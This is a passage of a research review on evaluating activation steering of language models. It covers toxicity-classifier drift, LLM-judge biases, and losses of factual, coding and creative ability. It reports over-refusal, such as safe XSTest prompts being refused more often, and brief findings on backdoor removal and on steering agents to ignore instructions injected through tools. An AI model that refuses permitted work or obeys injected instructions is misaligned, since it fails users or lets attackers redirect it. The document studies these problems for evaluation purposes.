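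### Perspective's changing scores

Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore old texts. Perspective had rated 21,744 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts as toxic in 2020, but it rated only 11,676 as toxic in February 2023.

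They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark for language models. The toxic share changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. For UDDIA, a detoxification method then only a few months old, rescoring the same texts lowered expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring alone thus produced a 29% drop, compared with the 16% drop that steering achieved on OPT, though the two figures summarise the scores differently.

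Because the toxicity scores mostly drifted downwards, a newly scored method looks better than it should when compared with another method's score published a few years ago. No single correction would fix this, because the drift differed between methods. For example, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods after rescoring than it had before.

Language also affects the scores. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective rates German text as much more toxic than text in other languages. On average, a moderator who relied on Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German as when the same tweets were translated into English. A vector that made a model answer German prompts in English could therefore appear to reduce toxicity.

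Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They note that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. This hardly matters for 20-token continuations, but it could miss toxic text later in a chatbot's long answer. They also describe a circular practice in which researchers use Perspective both to label training examples and to grade the resulting system. Steering studies can have the same problem. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, a vector built from its labels may partly encode that subject, and Perspective would then give lower toxicity scores when steering suppresses it.

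Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool.

### Classifier errors after a large fall

Even a classifier that never changed would become less informative as toxicity fell. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and a method cuts the number of toxic texts from 200 in 1,000 to 20:

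| | Truly toxic | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| After | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The number of flagged texts falls by 70%, from 220 to 67, although the number of harmful texts falls by 90%. Most of the remaining flags are mistakes, so reducing their number further may only teach the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

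Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when they tested several ways to make a language model less toxic. At least three people rated each sampled continuation, and their ratings confirmed that toxicity had fallen. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

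They also criticise the 20-token limit because it often leaves too little context to judge and can cut an innocent word short, leaving a swear word. With longer continuations, Perspective's scores tended to agree better with the human ratings.

### Comparing old results with new ones

A study that scored its steered and unsteered texts at the same time still shows that the score fell, but its figures can't safely be compared with those of a later paper, even if both used the same prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their generated texts with the scores and the date of scoring, and to rescore texts from competing methods instead of copying the published numbers. If the old texts are still available, researchers can score them together with new ones using a different classifier. Otherwise, someone will have to run the old models again.

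Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Running a new classifier on those texts would show where it differs from Perspective, but the archive can't be used to score new texts. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version, though they don't consider any existing tool a full replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so it reproduces Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without a new name, just as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers define harm in a prompt, but that prompt then has to be fixed and public too.

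*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists two newer prompt sets, one with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages and another with 2,546 prompts from real conversations with language models. The prompts in the second set are probably closer to how people use a chatbot than half-sentences from web pages are.

### Refusing and being harmless

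The easiest way to score answers to harmful requests is to count refusals, for example by searching each answer for "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". But a model can apologise and then give the instructions anyway, or it can answer without refusing and do no harm, perhaps by explaining how the law treats explosives. A steered model can also produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

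*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) steers models towards both refusal and compliance. It counts an answer as a success only if it has the intended label and isn't broken text, and separately reports how many prompts produced broken text at one or more steering strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) steers models towards a concept and labels each answer under-steered, successful or over-steered. It leaves out cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, so that steering gets no credit for them. Across all the strengths tested on three small models, only 11% to 23% of steered answers counted as successful.

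### Broken text can pass for safe text

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Without steering, 95 answers are coherent and 20 are harmful. With steering, 50 are coherent and 10 are harmful. If every harmful answer is coherent, steering halves the harmful share of all answers, from 20% to 10%, but the harmful share of coherent answers barely changes, from 21% (20 of 95) to 20% (10 of 50). Steering may have reduced harmful output only by making more answers incoherent.

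It is tempting to throw out the incoherent answers and compare only the rest. That has a bias of its own, because steering affects which answers stay in the comparison. The 95 coherent answers before steering and the 50 after it respond to different sets of prompts. The same totals could have come about in at least two ways:

| Unsteered answer → steered answer | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful → harmful | 10 | 10 |
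| Harmful → coherent and harmless | 0 | 10 |
| Harmful → incoherent | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless → coherent and harmless | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless → incoherent | 35 | 45 |
| Incoherent → incoherent | 5 | 5 |

In case 1, steering broke harmful and harmless answers at about the same rate and made none of the harmful ones safe. In case 2, it turned half of the harmful answers into coherent, harmless ones but broke 45 harmless answers. The filtered figures are 21% and 20% in both cases, so they don't show the improvement in case 2.

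Filtering out incoherent answers can also make steering look better than it is. If steering turned all 20 harmful answers into gibberish and left the others unchanged, the harmful share among coherent answers would fall to zero, even though the model had not learned to refuse anything.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a way to avoid dropping answers. A judge scores the target trait and coherence separately, and the researchers consider only steering strengths that keep at least 90% of baseline coherence. A similar rule in the example above would require 86 coherent answers and reject a setting with 50.

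It is better still to sort every answer as harmful, refused, incoherent or useful, and to keep all 100 in the total. An answer that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions counts as harmful, and one that ignores the question can go with the incoherent ones. The three invented vectors below all halve the number of harmful answers:

| | Harmful | Refused | Incoherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
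| Unsteered | 20 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Vector D | 10 | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Vector E | 10 | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| Vector F | 10 | 20 | 5 | 65 |

Vector D breaks the model, E makes it refuse most requests, and F appears to replace harmful answers with refusals. Results for harmful and harmless requests need separate tables, because a refusal is a good outcome for a harmful request but a failure for a harmless one.

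### Checking the judge

An LLM judge usually classifies the answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes distort the measured effect most when steering changes how often it makes them. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful both with and without steering. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers from the unsteered model and 40% of those from the steered one, it will report 18 harmful answers without steering and 12 with it, a false drop of one third.

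Steering towards refusal could easily cause such a gap, because it makes a model apologise more. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of an answer and asked 11 LLM judges whether the original or the altered version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, since the rest of the text was identical. Nine judges favoured the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. The effect was smaller when the answers came from two different models, but an apology still shifted the overall result by 10 points or more for five judges. Judges that agreed better with human raters weren't necessarily less influenced by the apology. All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better, but researchers can easily run the same test on their own judge.

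Written criteria have a limited effect on LLM judges. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition of safety in the prompt conflicted with their built-in one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, found that judges with high reported accuracy often did little better than chance on the unusual text that attacks produce. Strongly steered text is also unusual, so researchers should check the judge on steered answers at the steering strengths they report.

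The amount of human rating varies widely between studies. For *MetaSteer* (2026), one postgraduate rated 50 outputs, with agreement of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Fan and colleagues had three people label 600 steered answers, 100 for each pairing of model and method.

Judges may be least reliable at rating how badly a text has degraded. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked its judge on 100 outputs, and the judge matched the human verdict 99% of the time on sentiment but only 73% of the time on a five-point fluency scale. Coarser labels seem to work better. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge classified each answer as normal, related to the target concept or corrupted, and it matched a human's labels 94% of the time.

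The way a study reports agreement also matters. Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same label from the judge and the human. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters had assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. In *Steering Without Breaking*, two human raters agreed on sentiment 98% of the time, but kappa was near zero because almost every text had the same label. The paper treats raw agreement as the better guide in such cases.

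For rare harms, raw agreement is more misleading than kappa. Suppose a judge and a human each flag one of 100 answers as harmful, but each flags a different one. They agree on 98% of the answers, yet kappa is about −0.01, which reflects that they never agreed on a harmful answer. A judge that called every answer harmless would have a higher raw agreement with the human, 99%.

A good check of the judge reports two figures, separately for steered and unsteered answers: the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged, and the share of harmless answers that it flagged by mistake. The raters who check the judge's labels shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. They also need to see some answers that the judge labelled harmless, because otherwise nobody can tell which harmful answers it missed.

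### Multiple-choice answers and free text

A judge is unnecessary if the model only has to pick option A or B, but then the result may not apply to ordinary conversation. Pres and colleagues set four requirements for tests of steering:

- The test uses open-ended answers.
- It considers the probabilities the model assigns to words, and not just one sampled text.
- It allows comparison between behaviours.
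- It includes a baseline.

A steering vector can work on a question with lettered options and fail when the options are removed, as the corrigibility vector in the last section did. That demonstration used a single prompt, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. One possible cause is that the vector came from multiple-choice prompts and partly encodes how to answer them.

To meet their own requirements, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the target behaviour and one showing the opposite. They then measured how steering changed the log-probability of each continuation. These are the results for the quarter of cases where the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the target behaviour. They rescaled the log-probabilities, so the signs and relative sizes matter more than the units.

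| Steering towards | Rise for target text | Fall for opposite text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (inference-time intervention) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Corrigibility (contrastive activation addition) | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Short-term thinking (contrastive activation addition) | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The truthfulness method, which alters selected parts of the model's attention layers, made truthful text more likely and false text less likely. The vector for short-term thinking made both short-term text and its opposite less likely. Measuring only the opposite text would have made this look like a success. A safety test can mislead in the same way if it records that harmful text became less likely without checking whether good answers did too.

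This method doesn't fully meet the first requirement either. It measures the probability the steered model assigns to text that GPT-4 wrote, and the model might never produce such text itself.

### What a model reports about itself

Some researchers ask a model how it would behave. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering changes these self-reports and actual behaviour together. They used nine methods to build vectors for risk-taking and applied them to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered two questionnaires and played a card game and a balloon-pumping game, in which going further could earn more but risked a loss.

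They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The table gives the number of tests that passed:

| What the vector came from | Self-reports | Choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitude to risk | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |

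Vectors from personality descriptions changed what the models reported but had no detectable effect on what they chose. Vectors from the models' choices mainly changed their choices, with little effect on their reports. Vectors from instructions seemed to affect both, but they kept only 32% of their effect on choices once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a general preference for larger quantities. Kocielnik and colleagues could also make reports and choices move in opposite directions by combining two vectors, which worked for 69% to 89% of the opposing combinations, depending on the model.

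A steered model that says it would never help with a cyberattack might therefore help with one anyway. The study covers only risk-taking in small models, whose choices were measured from token probabilities in games, so it doesn't show that models' words and actions also differ for harmful requests. Still, the result makes a questionnaire poor evidence of a fall in harm unless researchers also test what the model does. Testing one kind of behaviour may not be enough either, because the vectors built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

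## How can one tell whether factual, technical and creative abilities have survived?

Steering can make a model's text less harmful but also make the model worse at ordinary work. The model may recall fewer facts, make more arithmetic mistakes, or give every story the same plot. Most steering studies look for such losses with MMLU, perplexity or both. These measures detect severe damage, but a model can do well on both while its written answers get worse.

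### What perplexity and MMLU miss

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles measures how well the steered model predicts each token of a human's text from the correct tokens before it. A bad prediction doesn't affect later ones, because the model continues from the article's text rather than its own output. When the model writes its own answer, a bad token stays in the text, and the model bases the rest of the answer on it.

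Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so rare but serious errors barely change it. Suppose an unsteered model has a perplexity of 10. At one position in every 200, steering cuts the probability of the right token to a tenth of what it was, and changes nothing elsewhere. Perplexity rises only to about 10.1. But a 600-token answer has three such positions on average, and if one of them is a date or a minus sign, the answer may be wrong.

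Measuring perplexity on the model's own output has a different flaw. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out that a repetitive loop often has low perplexity, while an original idea may have high perplexity because it is statistically rare.

A steered model can also stay fluent while losing knowledge. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to follow the form of an argument and ignore its content. At the best steering strengths, perplexity hardly changed. But scores on factual tasks dropped sharply as steering suppressed content, while scores on formal logic often held up better.

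MMLU has a simpler limitation. The model usually answers with a single letter, so the test can't show whether steering makes it ramble or repeat itself after 300 tokens. Methods that add the vector only after the user's prompt may steer just a token or two before the model gives its letter. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes attempts to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models. It reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

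Other studies found similar gaps. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steers models to acknowledge the hints they receive. Accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others, but the share of broken reasoning traces rose by two to three percentage points on average. Raj moved from multiple-choice tests to written answers, comparing sets of three answers, one steered in each direction and one unsteered. In 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1, an answer was unfinished even at the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these sets before judging, so the scores don't reflect that damage.

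*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery's group also found that strong steering made open-ended text worse. But the group measured small MMLU losses under weaker steering, so the two results together don't show that MMLU failed to detect a loss of quality.

### Recalling facts

Free-text questions require a model to recall the answer, whereas multiple-choice questions only require it to recognise the right answer among the options. TriviaQA, a common free-text benchmark, consists of general-knowledge questions with short answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses both MMLU and TriviaQA and describes the scores as virtually unchanged by steering, with the largest changes typically below 5%.

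A benchmark can show that an ability survived only if the unsteered model scores well above chance on it. One of the unsteered models in that study scored 22.0% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering could hardly have lowered its score. The same model got 33.7% on TriviaQA, so its low MMLU score probably reflects trouble with the format more than a lack of knowledge.

Free-text answers are harder to mark. A program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer because steering made the model wordier. An LLM judge given the correct answer can allow for different wording. Researchers should still have it sort answers into right, wrong and declined, because "I don't know" is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone the way a wrong answer can.

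Accuracy also leaves out confidence, which affects whether a user checks an answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, both before and after steering:

| | Confidence given | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 50 questions | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| Unsteered, other 50 questions | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Steered, all 100 questions | 90% | 70 | 30 |

The unsteered model's confidence matches its results, and it gives only five wrong answers with 90% confidence. The steered model gives 30. The Brier score measures this by taking the difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) for each question, squaring it, and averaging the squares. Lower is better. Here steering raises the score from 0.17 to 0.25, which is what a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

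Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities or by asking it for a percentage. They should do both where they can, since steering may change what a model reports about itself without changing how it behaves. Neither number helps much with a long answer that mixes true and false claims, so someone has to check those claims one by one.

### The persona-vectors dispute

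A disagreement about MMLU losses shows how much the measured loss depends on the baseline. For *Persona vectors*, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, then tried two remedies. One was ordinary activation steering, which subtracts the trait's vector while the model runs. It reversed the personality changes, but the team said it also made the model "less intelligent".

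The other remedy, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The team reported "little-to-no degradation" on MMLU with this method.

A reader questioned that claim using the team's own chart. With the vector for evil at a coefficient of 1.0, the evil score fell from about 90% to 50%, but MMLU also fell, from about 58% to 50%. An eight-point loss would fail even the loosest margin Raj tried.

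In a reply to another reader, the team described a test on harmless medical data, with the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0. MMLU was 72.3 after training with steering, 68.8 after training without it, and 72.4 before any training. The steered model scored 3.5 points higher than the model trained without steering, and 0.1 lower than the original model. This is good evidence that preventative steering can be harmless on clean data, but the team's reply didn't address the eight-point loss on bad data.

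The team's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* added a free-text test. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts that postdated its original training data, then asked about each fact in new words. Learning the facts also made the model hallucinate more, so they steered against hallucination. For each method, they used the coefficient that brought hallucination back to its starting level.

| | New facts answered correctly |
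|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| After training, unsteered | 93% |
| After training, steered while running | 37% |
| Steered during training only | 79% |

Steering while the model ran also lowered MMLU scores substantially. Preventative steering left them intact, but the model's accuracy on the new facts was 14 points lower, a loss that MMLU scores alone would not have shown.

The judge checked only whether each answer matched the fact. A vector against hallucination may well make a model answer "I don't know" more often, and those answers would count as failures, just as false ones would. The fall from 93% to 37% could therefore include facts the model retained but did not state.

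*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests preventative steering more fully, measuring MMLU, coherence and compliance with harmful requests at every coefficient from 0 to 3. But for steering while the model runs, it measures only the trait and coherence, so its results can't be used to compare the two methods on MMLU.

### Summaries that invent facts

Summarising tests a different factual skill, staying faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors to change the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 articles per setting.

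At steering strengths beyond about 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts in their summaries that suited the steering, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment steering led the models to invent more facts than readability steering did, probably because it is easier to simplify a sentence without changing the facts than to make bad news sound good. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

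Steering the models to write more toxic summaries, against their safety training, damaged quality the most. On Llama 8B, quality fell substantially at strengths above 1, before toxicity started to rise at 2. Since the unsteered summaries had almost no toxicity, the study can't show whether steering the other way would reduce it, or how much that would lower quality.

Braun and colleagues measured quality with perplexity, repetition, and similarity to a human-written summary. None of these directly measures factual accuracy. A summary that changes "profits fell by 8%" to "profits rose by 8%" may score almost as well on all three. The researchers based their description of invented facts on reading the summaries. To count those facts, a judge would have to compare each claim with the source article.

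Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It gave weaker control than steering on small models and about equal control on large ones. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

### Fourteen steering goals on MMLU

MMLU can reveal more if the model has to write out its reasoning before it picks a letter. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used it this way to test Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool writes examples with and without that behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that separate them, and chooses a value for each feature.

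The researchers wrote 14 steering goals. Ten were ordinary styles, such as funny, concise or educational, and four had some bearing on safety: persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading. They took three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 171 in all, and ran every goal on every question under four conditions, which gave 9,576 answers for each of two Llama models. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for how well they showed the intended behaviour and how coherent they were, with 5 as the best score.

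| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, prompted and steered | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
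| Llama 70B, prompted and steered | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 64% to 46% and the larger model's from 86% to 73%. The paper's headline drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, are slightly larger because they compare steering with prompting rather than with the unsteered model.

Accuracy differed widely between goals, which the averages don't show. On the 8B model, steering towards concise or diplomatic answers left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering towards humour cut it to 32.2%, and towards an educational style to 24.7%, which is about what guessing would give. MMLU answers already tend to be formal and analytical, so some goals required the model to change much more than others did.

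Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting failures. The model had to put its choice after an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues marked answers without a valid tag as wrong. They found that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent text, so many of these answers probably were bad. But a model that reasons correctly to the right option and omits the tag hasn't lost the knowledge. Reporting two scores would help, one that requires the tag and one in which a judge looks for the choice anywhere in the answer.

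Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.3 on both models, and Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts reasoning itself and not just the surface of the text. Part of that correlation comes from the same scoring rule, because incoherent answers tended to lack tags and so automatically counted as wrong. The correlation is also too weak for coherence to substitute for accuracy, since coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

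The study tested one tool only at its default strength, so a weaker setting might have done much less harm. Its case for prompting is also limited because it didn't compare prompting and steering at equal effect. On the 70B model, prompting kept accuracy intact but raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, whereas steering raised it by 0.48.

### Losses from steering refusal

O'Brien and colleagues steered towards refusing harmful requests, which was not one of Sprejer's goals. The drop in MMLU scores described earlier was part of a broader decline. The table adds TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It also shows refusals on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

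| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 21.6% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature held at 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% | 36.4% |
| Refusal feature held at 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% | 45.6% |

The steered model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, yet its accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics. The safety instruction left ability almost unchanged and reduced the average attack success rate to 29.4%, slightly lower than the stronger steering did. But it caused more refusals on XSTest than steering did.

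A model can also withhold an answer without visibly refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, because refusal-related activity inside the model kept it from attending to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

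Something similar might explain part of O'Brien's result. With the refusal feature always on, Phi-3 Mini may have treated ordinary questions as ones it shouldn't answer. But this can't explain the whole result, because amplifying a feature for Western philosophy instead could lower benchmark scores even further. It also led the model to make things up, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a preliminary test by O'Brien's group on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal steering also lowered the MMLU score, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

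On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 Mini chose option C far more often than any other. A model that always chose C would score about 25% regardless of its knowledge, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from a bias toward one letter. Repeating each question with the options in a different order, or with no options, would help to separate that bias from lost knowledge.

### Mathematics, code and exact instructions

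Mathematics problems are useful because the model has to get a chain of steps right and the final number is easy to check, but formatting can distort the score. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, and it largely preserved benchmark scores. However, its results on a small version of GSM8K rose and fell with the angle of rotation because the scoring was highly sensitive to format, even though the model often reached the correct number. As with Sprejer's missing tags, it is worth reporting both a strict score and a lenient one. The lenient score is the better guide to whether the model can still do the mathematics, and the strict score to whether software can still read its answers.

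The problems must also be hard enough to reveal a loss of ability. Yang and colleagues test mathematics for side effects, but use only Level 1 problems from the MATH benchmark, the easiest of its five levels. These wouldn't reveal a loss that affected only longer derivations. Very hard problems don't help either, because if the unsteered model already fails nearly all of them, its score can't fall much further. A set on which the unsteered model gets perhaps half to three-quarters right leaves room to see a change.

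The standard way to test coding ability is to run the code the model writes. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) uses two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and counts an answer as correct only if it passes the test cases. Its method steers models toward correct reasoning and raised the HumanEval score by about four points on both models tested, so steering doesn't always reduce technical ability. But code that passes tests may still be insecure, inefficient or hard to maintain, and writing a short function is much easier than fixing a fault in a large program. Tests of a vector meant to prevent help with cyberattacks should also include ordinary security work, such as patching a vulnerable login page, because the vector seems most likely to interfere there.

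Exact instruction following needs its own test, because a model can solve a problem correctly but format the answer in a way that breaks the program using it. The benchmark IFEval gives instructions that simple code can check. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) lists the types of instruction in IFEval, which include writing in JSON (a common data format), using only capital letters, including certain words and keeping to a length. IFEval needs no judge, so its scores can't drift as Perspective's did. But an answer in perfect JSON passes even if every value in it is false, so the same answers also need a check for correctness.

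### Long tasks

Small losses matter much more when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 50 steps 61% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable does so 36% of the time. On a benchmark of 200 single-step questions, the same one-point drop would mean two more wrong answers, which few researchers would notice.

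Real agents can sometimes fix their mistakes. If the agent caught and fixed half of its errors, the two completion rates would be 78% and 61%. Errors also cluster in difficult tasks, so the formula underestimates the completion rate for a mixed set. But steering may make an agent worse at noticing its own errors, and testing single steps would not reveal this.

The effect of steering may also build up. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites work by Brumley and colleagues, who found that one kind of steering vector made text less fluent when they applied it over multiple generation steps.

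Researchers can test this directly by giving the steered and unsteered models whole tasks in the same environment and counting how many each finishes. They should also record the number of steps and the point of the first serious error, since a steered agent may finish just as often but take twice as long. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) steered agents to ignore instructions hidden in the text their tools returned. The agents kept 93% to 100% of their performance on harmless tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text.

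### Creative writing

Stories have no single correct answer, so the basic test of creative ability is a blind comparison. Raters see a prompt with one steered and one unsteered story, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they prefer or call a tie. *XTC* (2026) is a useful example, although it tests a way of choosing tokens rather than steering. It used 100 creative-writing prompts and three raters per pair, and asked about creativity and quality separately. Raters found the XTC text more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary text more creative in 21.0%, with the rest tied. They rated the XTC text at least as good in quality in 84.4%.

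An LLM judge can make the same comparison more cheaply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers to general instructions with the unsteered model's. A win rate below 50% suggests damage. On Llama 3.3 70B, one method maintained its AlpacaEval score and stayed within about three points of the unsteered model on MMLU. Another did worse on both when steering towards honesty, and lost 16 points on MMLU because it also strongly steered harmless text.

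A 50% win rate can mean that quality has survived or that raters chose at random, so a poor test can make any vector look harmless. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three raters compared stories from two models. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, was 0.72 for creativity but −0.17 for quality, slightly worse than chance. The researchers replaced the human quality ratings with automatic ones.

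Automatic ratings can miss differences that people see. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares an ordinary aligned model with a method for producing more varied text. Their automatic quality scores were almost the same, 5.93 and 5.85. But on one set of prompts, four expert raters gave the ordinary model 2.83 and the new method 4.04, and they agreed closely with each other. Some human comparison is therefore hard to avoid. Including a few deliberately spoiled stories helps check that the raters can spot a real decline.

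Short creativity puzzles aren't a good substitute for stories as a test of creative ability either. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) compares activation steering with a method that changes the model's weights. On a test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible, the two scored 93.9 and 94.1. On open-ended creative tasks judged by people, only the weight-changing method showed a reliable improvement.

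#### The brief and the length

Readers may prefer a story that ignores what the user asked for. If the user wanted a second-person ghost story with no dialogue, a first-person story full of conversation is a failure, however charming it is. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), raters saw the full task and a checklist of its requirements along with the two unlabelled texts. For a separate set of 30 pairs, raters gave one preference for following the constraints and another for overall writing quality. Steering studies could do the same.

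Length can also bias the comparison, because raters may mistake a longer text for a richer one. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces 1,800 pairs of creative texts designed to separate taste from objective signs of quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 of these pairs, matched for length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Researchers can use such pairs to check whether a judge responds to style when it can't rely on length. But these pairs exclude ties and require a clear gap between the human scores, so a judge that does well on them may still miss the subtler effects of mild steering.

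Matching steered and unsteered stories by length has the same flaw as filtering out incoherent answers. If steering makes a model stop early, the shortened stories drop out of the comparison. A safer method is to ask both models for the same length, keep every story, and report separately how often each model came close to that length.

#### Variety

A pairwise preference test compares one story from each model at a time, so it can't detect a loss of variety. Suppose a steered model answers every request for a sea story with the same excellent tale about a lighthouse keeper. It could win every comparison, but a user who asked for ten ideas would get only one. To test variety, researchers need to sample perhaps ten stories per prompt from each model, at the same temperature, and compare the stories within each group.

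Simple counts help a little. Braun and colleagues use Distinct-2, the share of neighbouring word pairs in a text that are distinct, which falls when a model gets stuck in a loop. It wouldn't detect that ten differently worded stories were all about lighthouse keepers. Human raters can look at whole groups of stories, but they often disagree about what counts as varied. Their agreement on diversity, measured by kappa, was 0.42 in *CreativeInstruct* and 0.27 in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. A narrower question, such as how many different plots a group contains, may be easier.

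Steering that makes a model less coherent will also make its stories less alike, so a rise in variety is an improvement only if the stories' quality and adherence to the brief do not decline.

#### Dark themes

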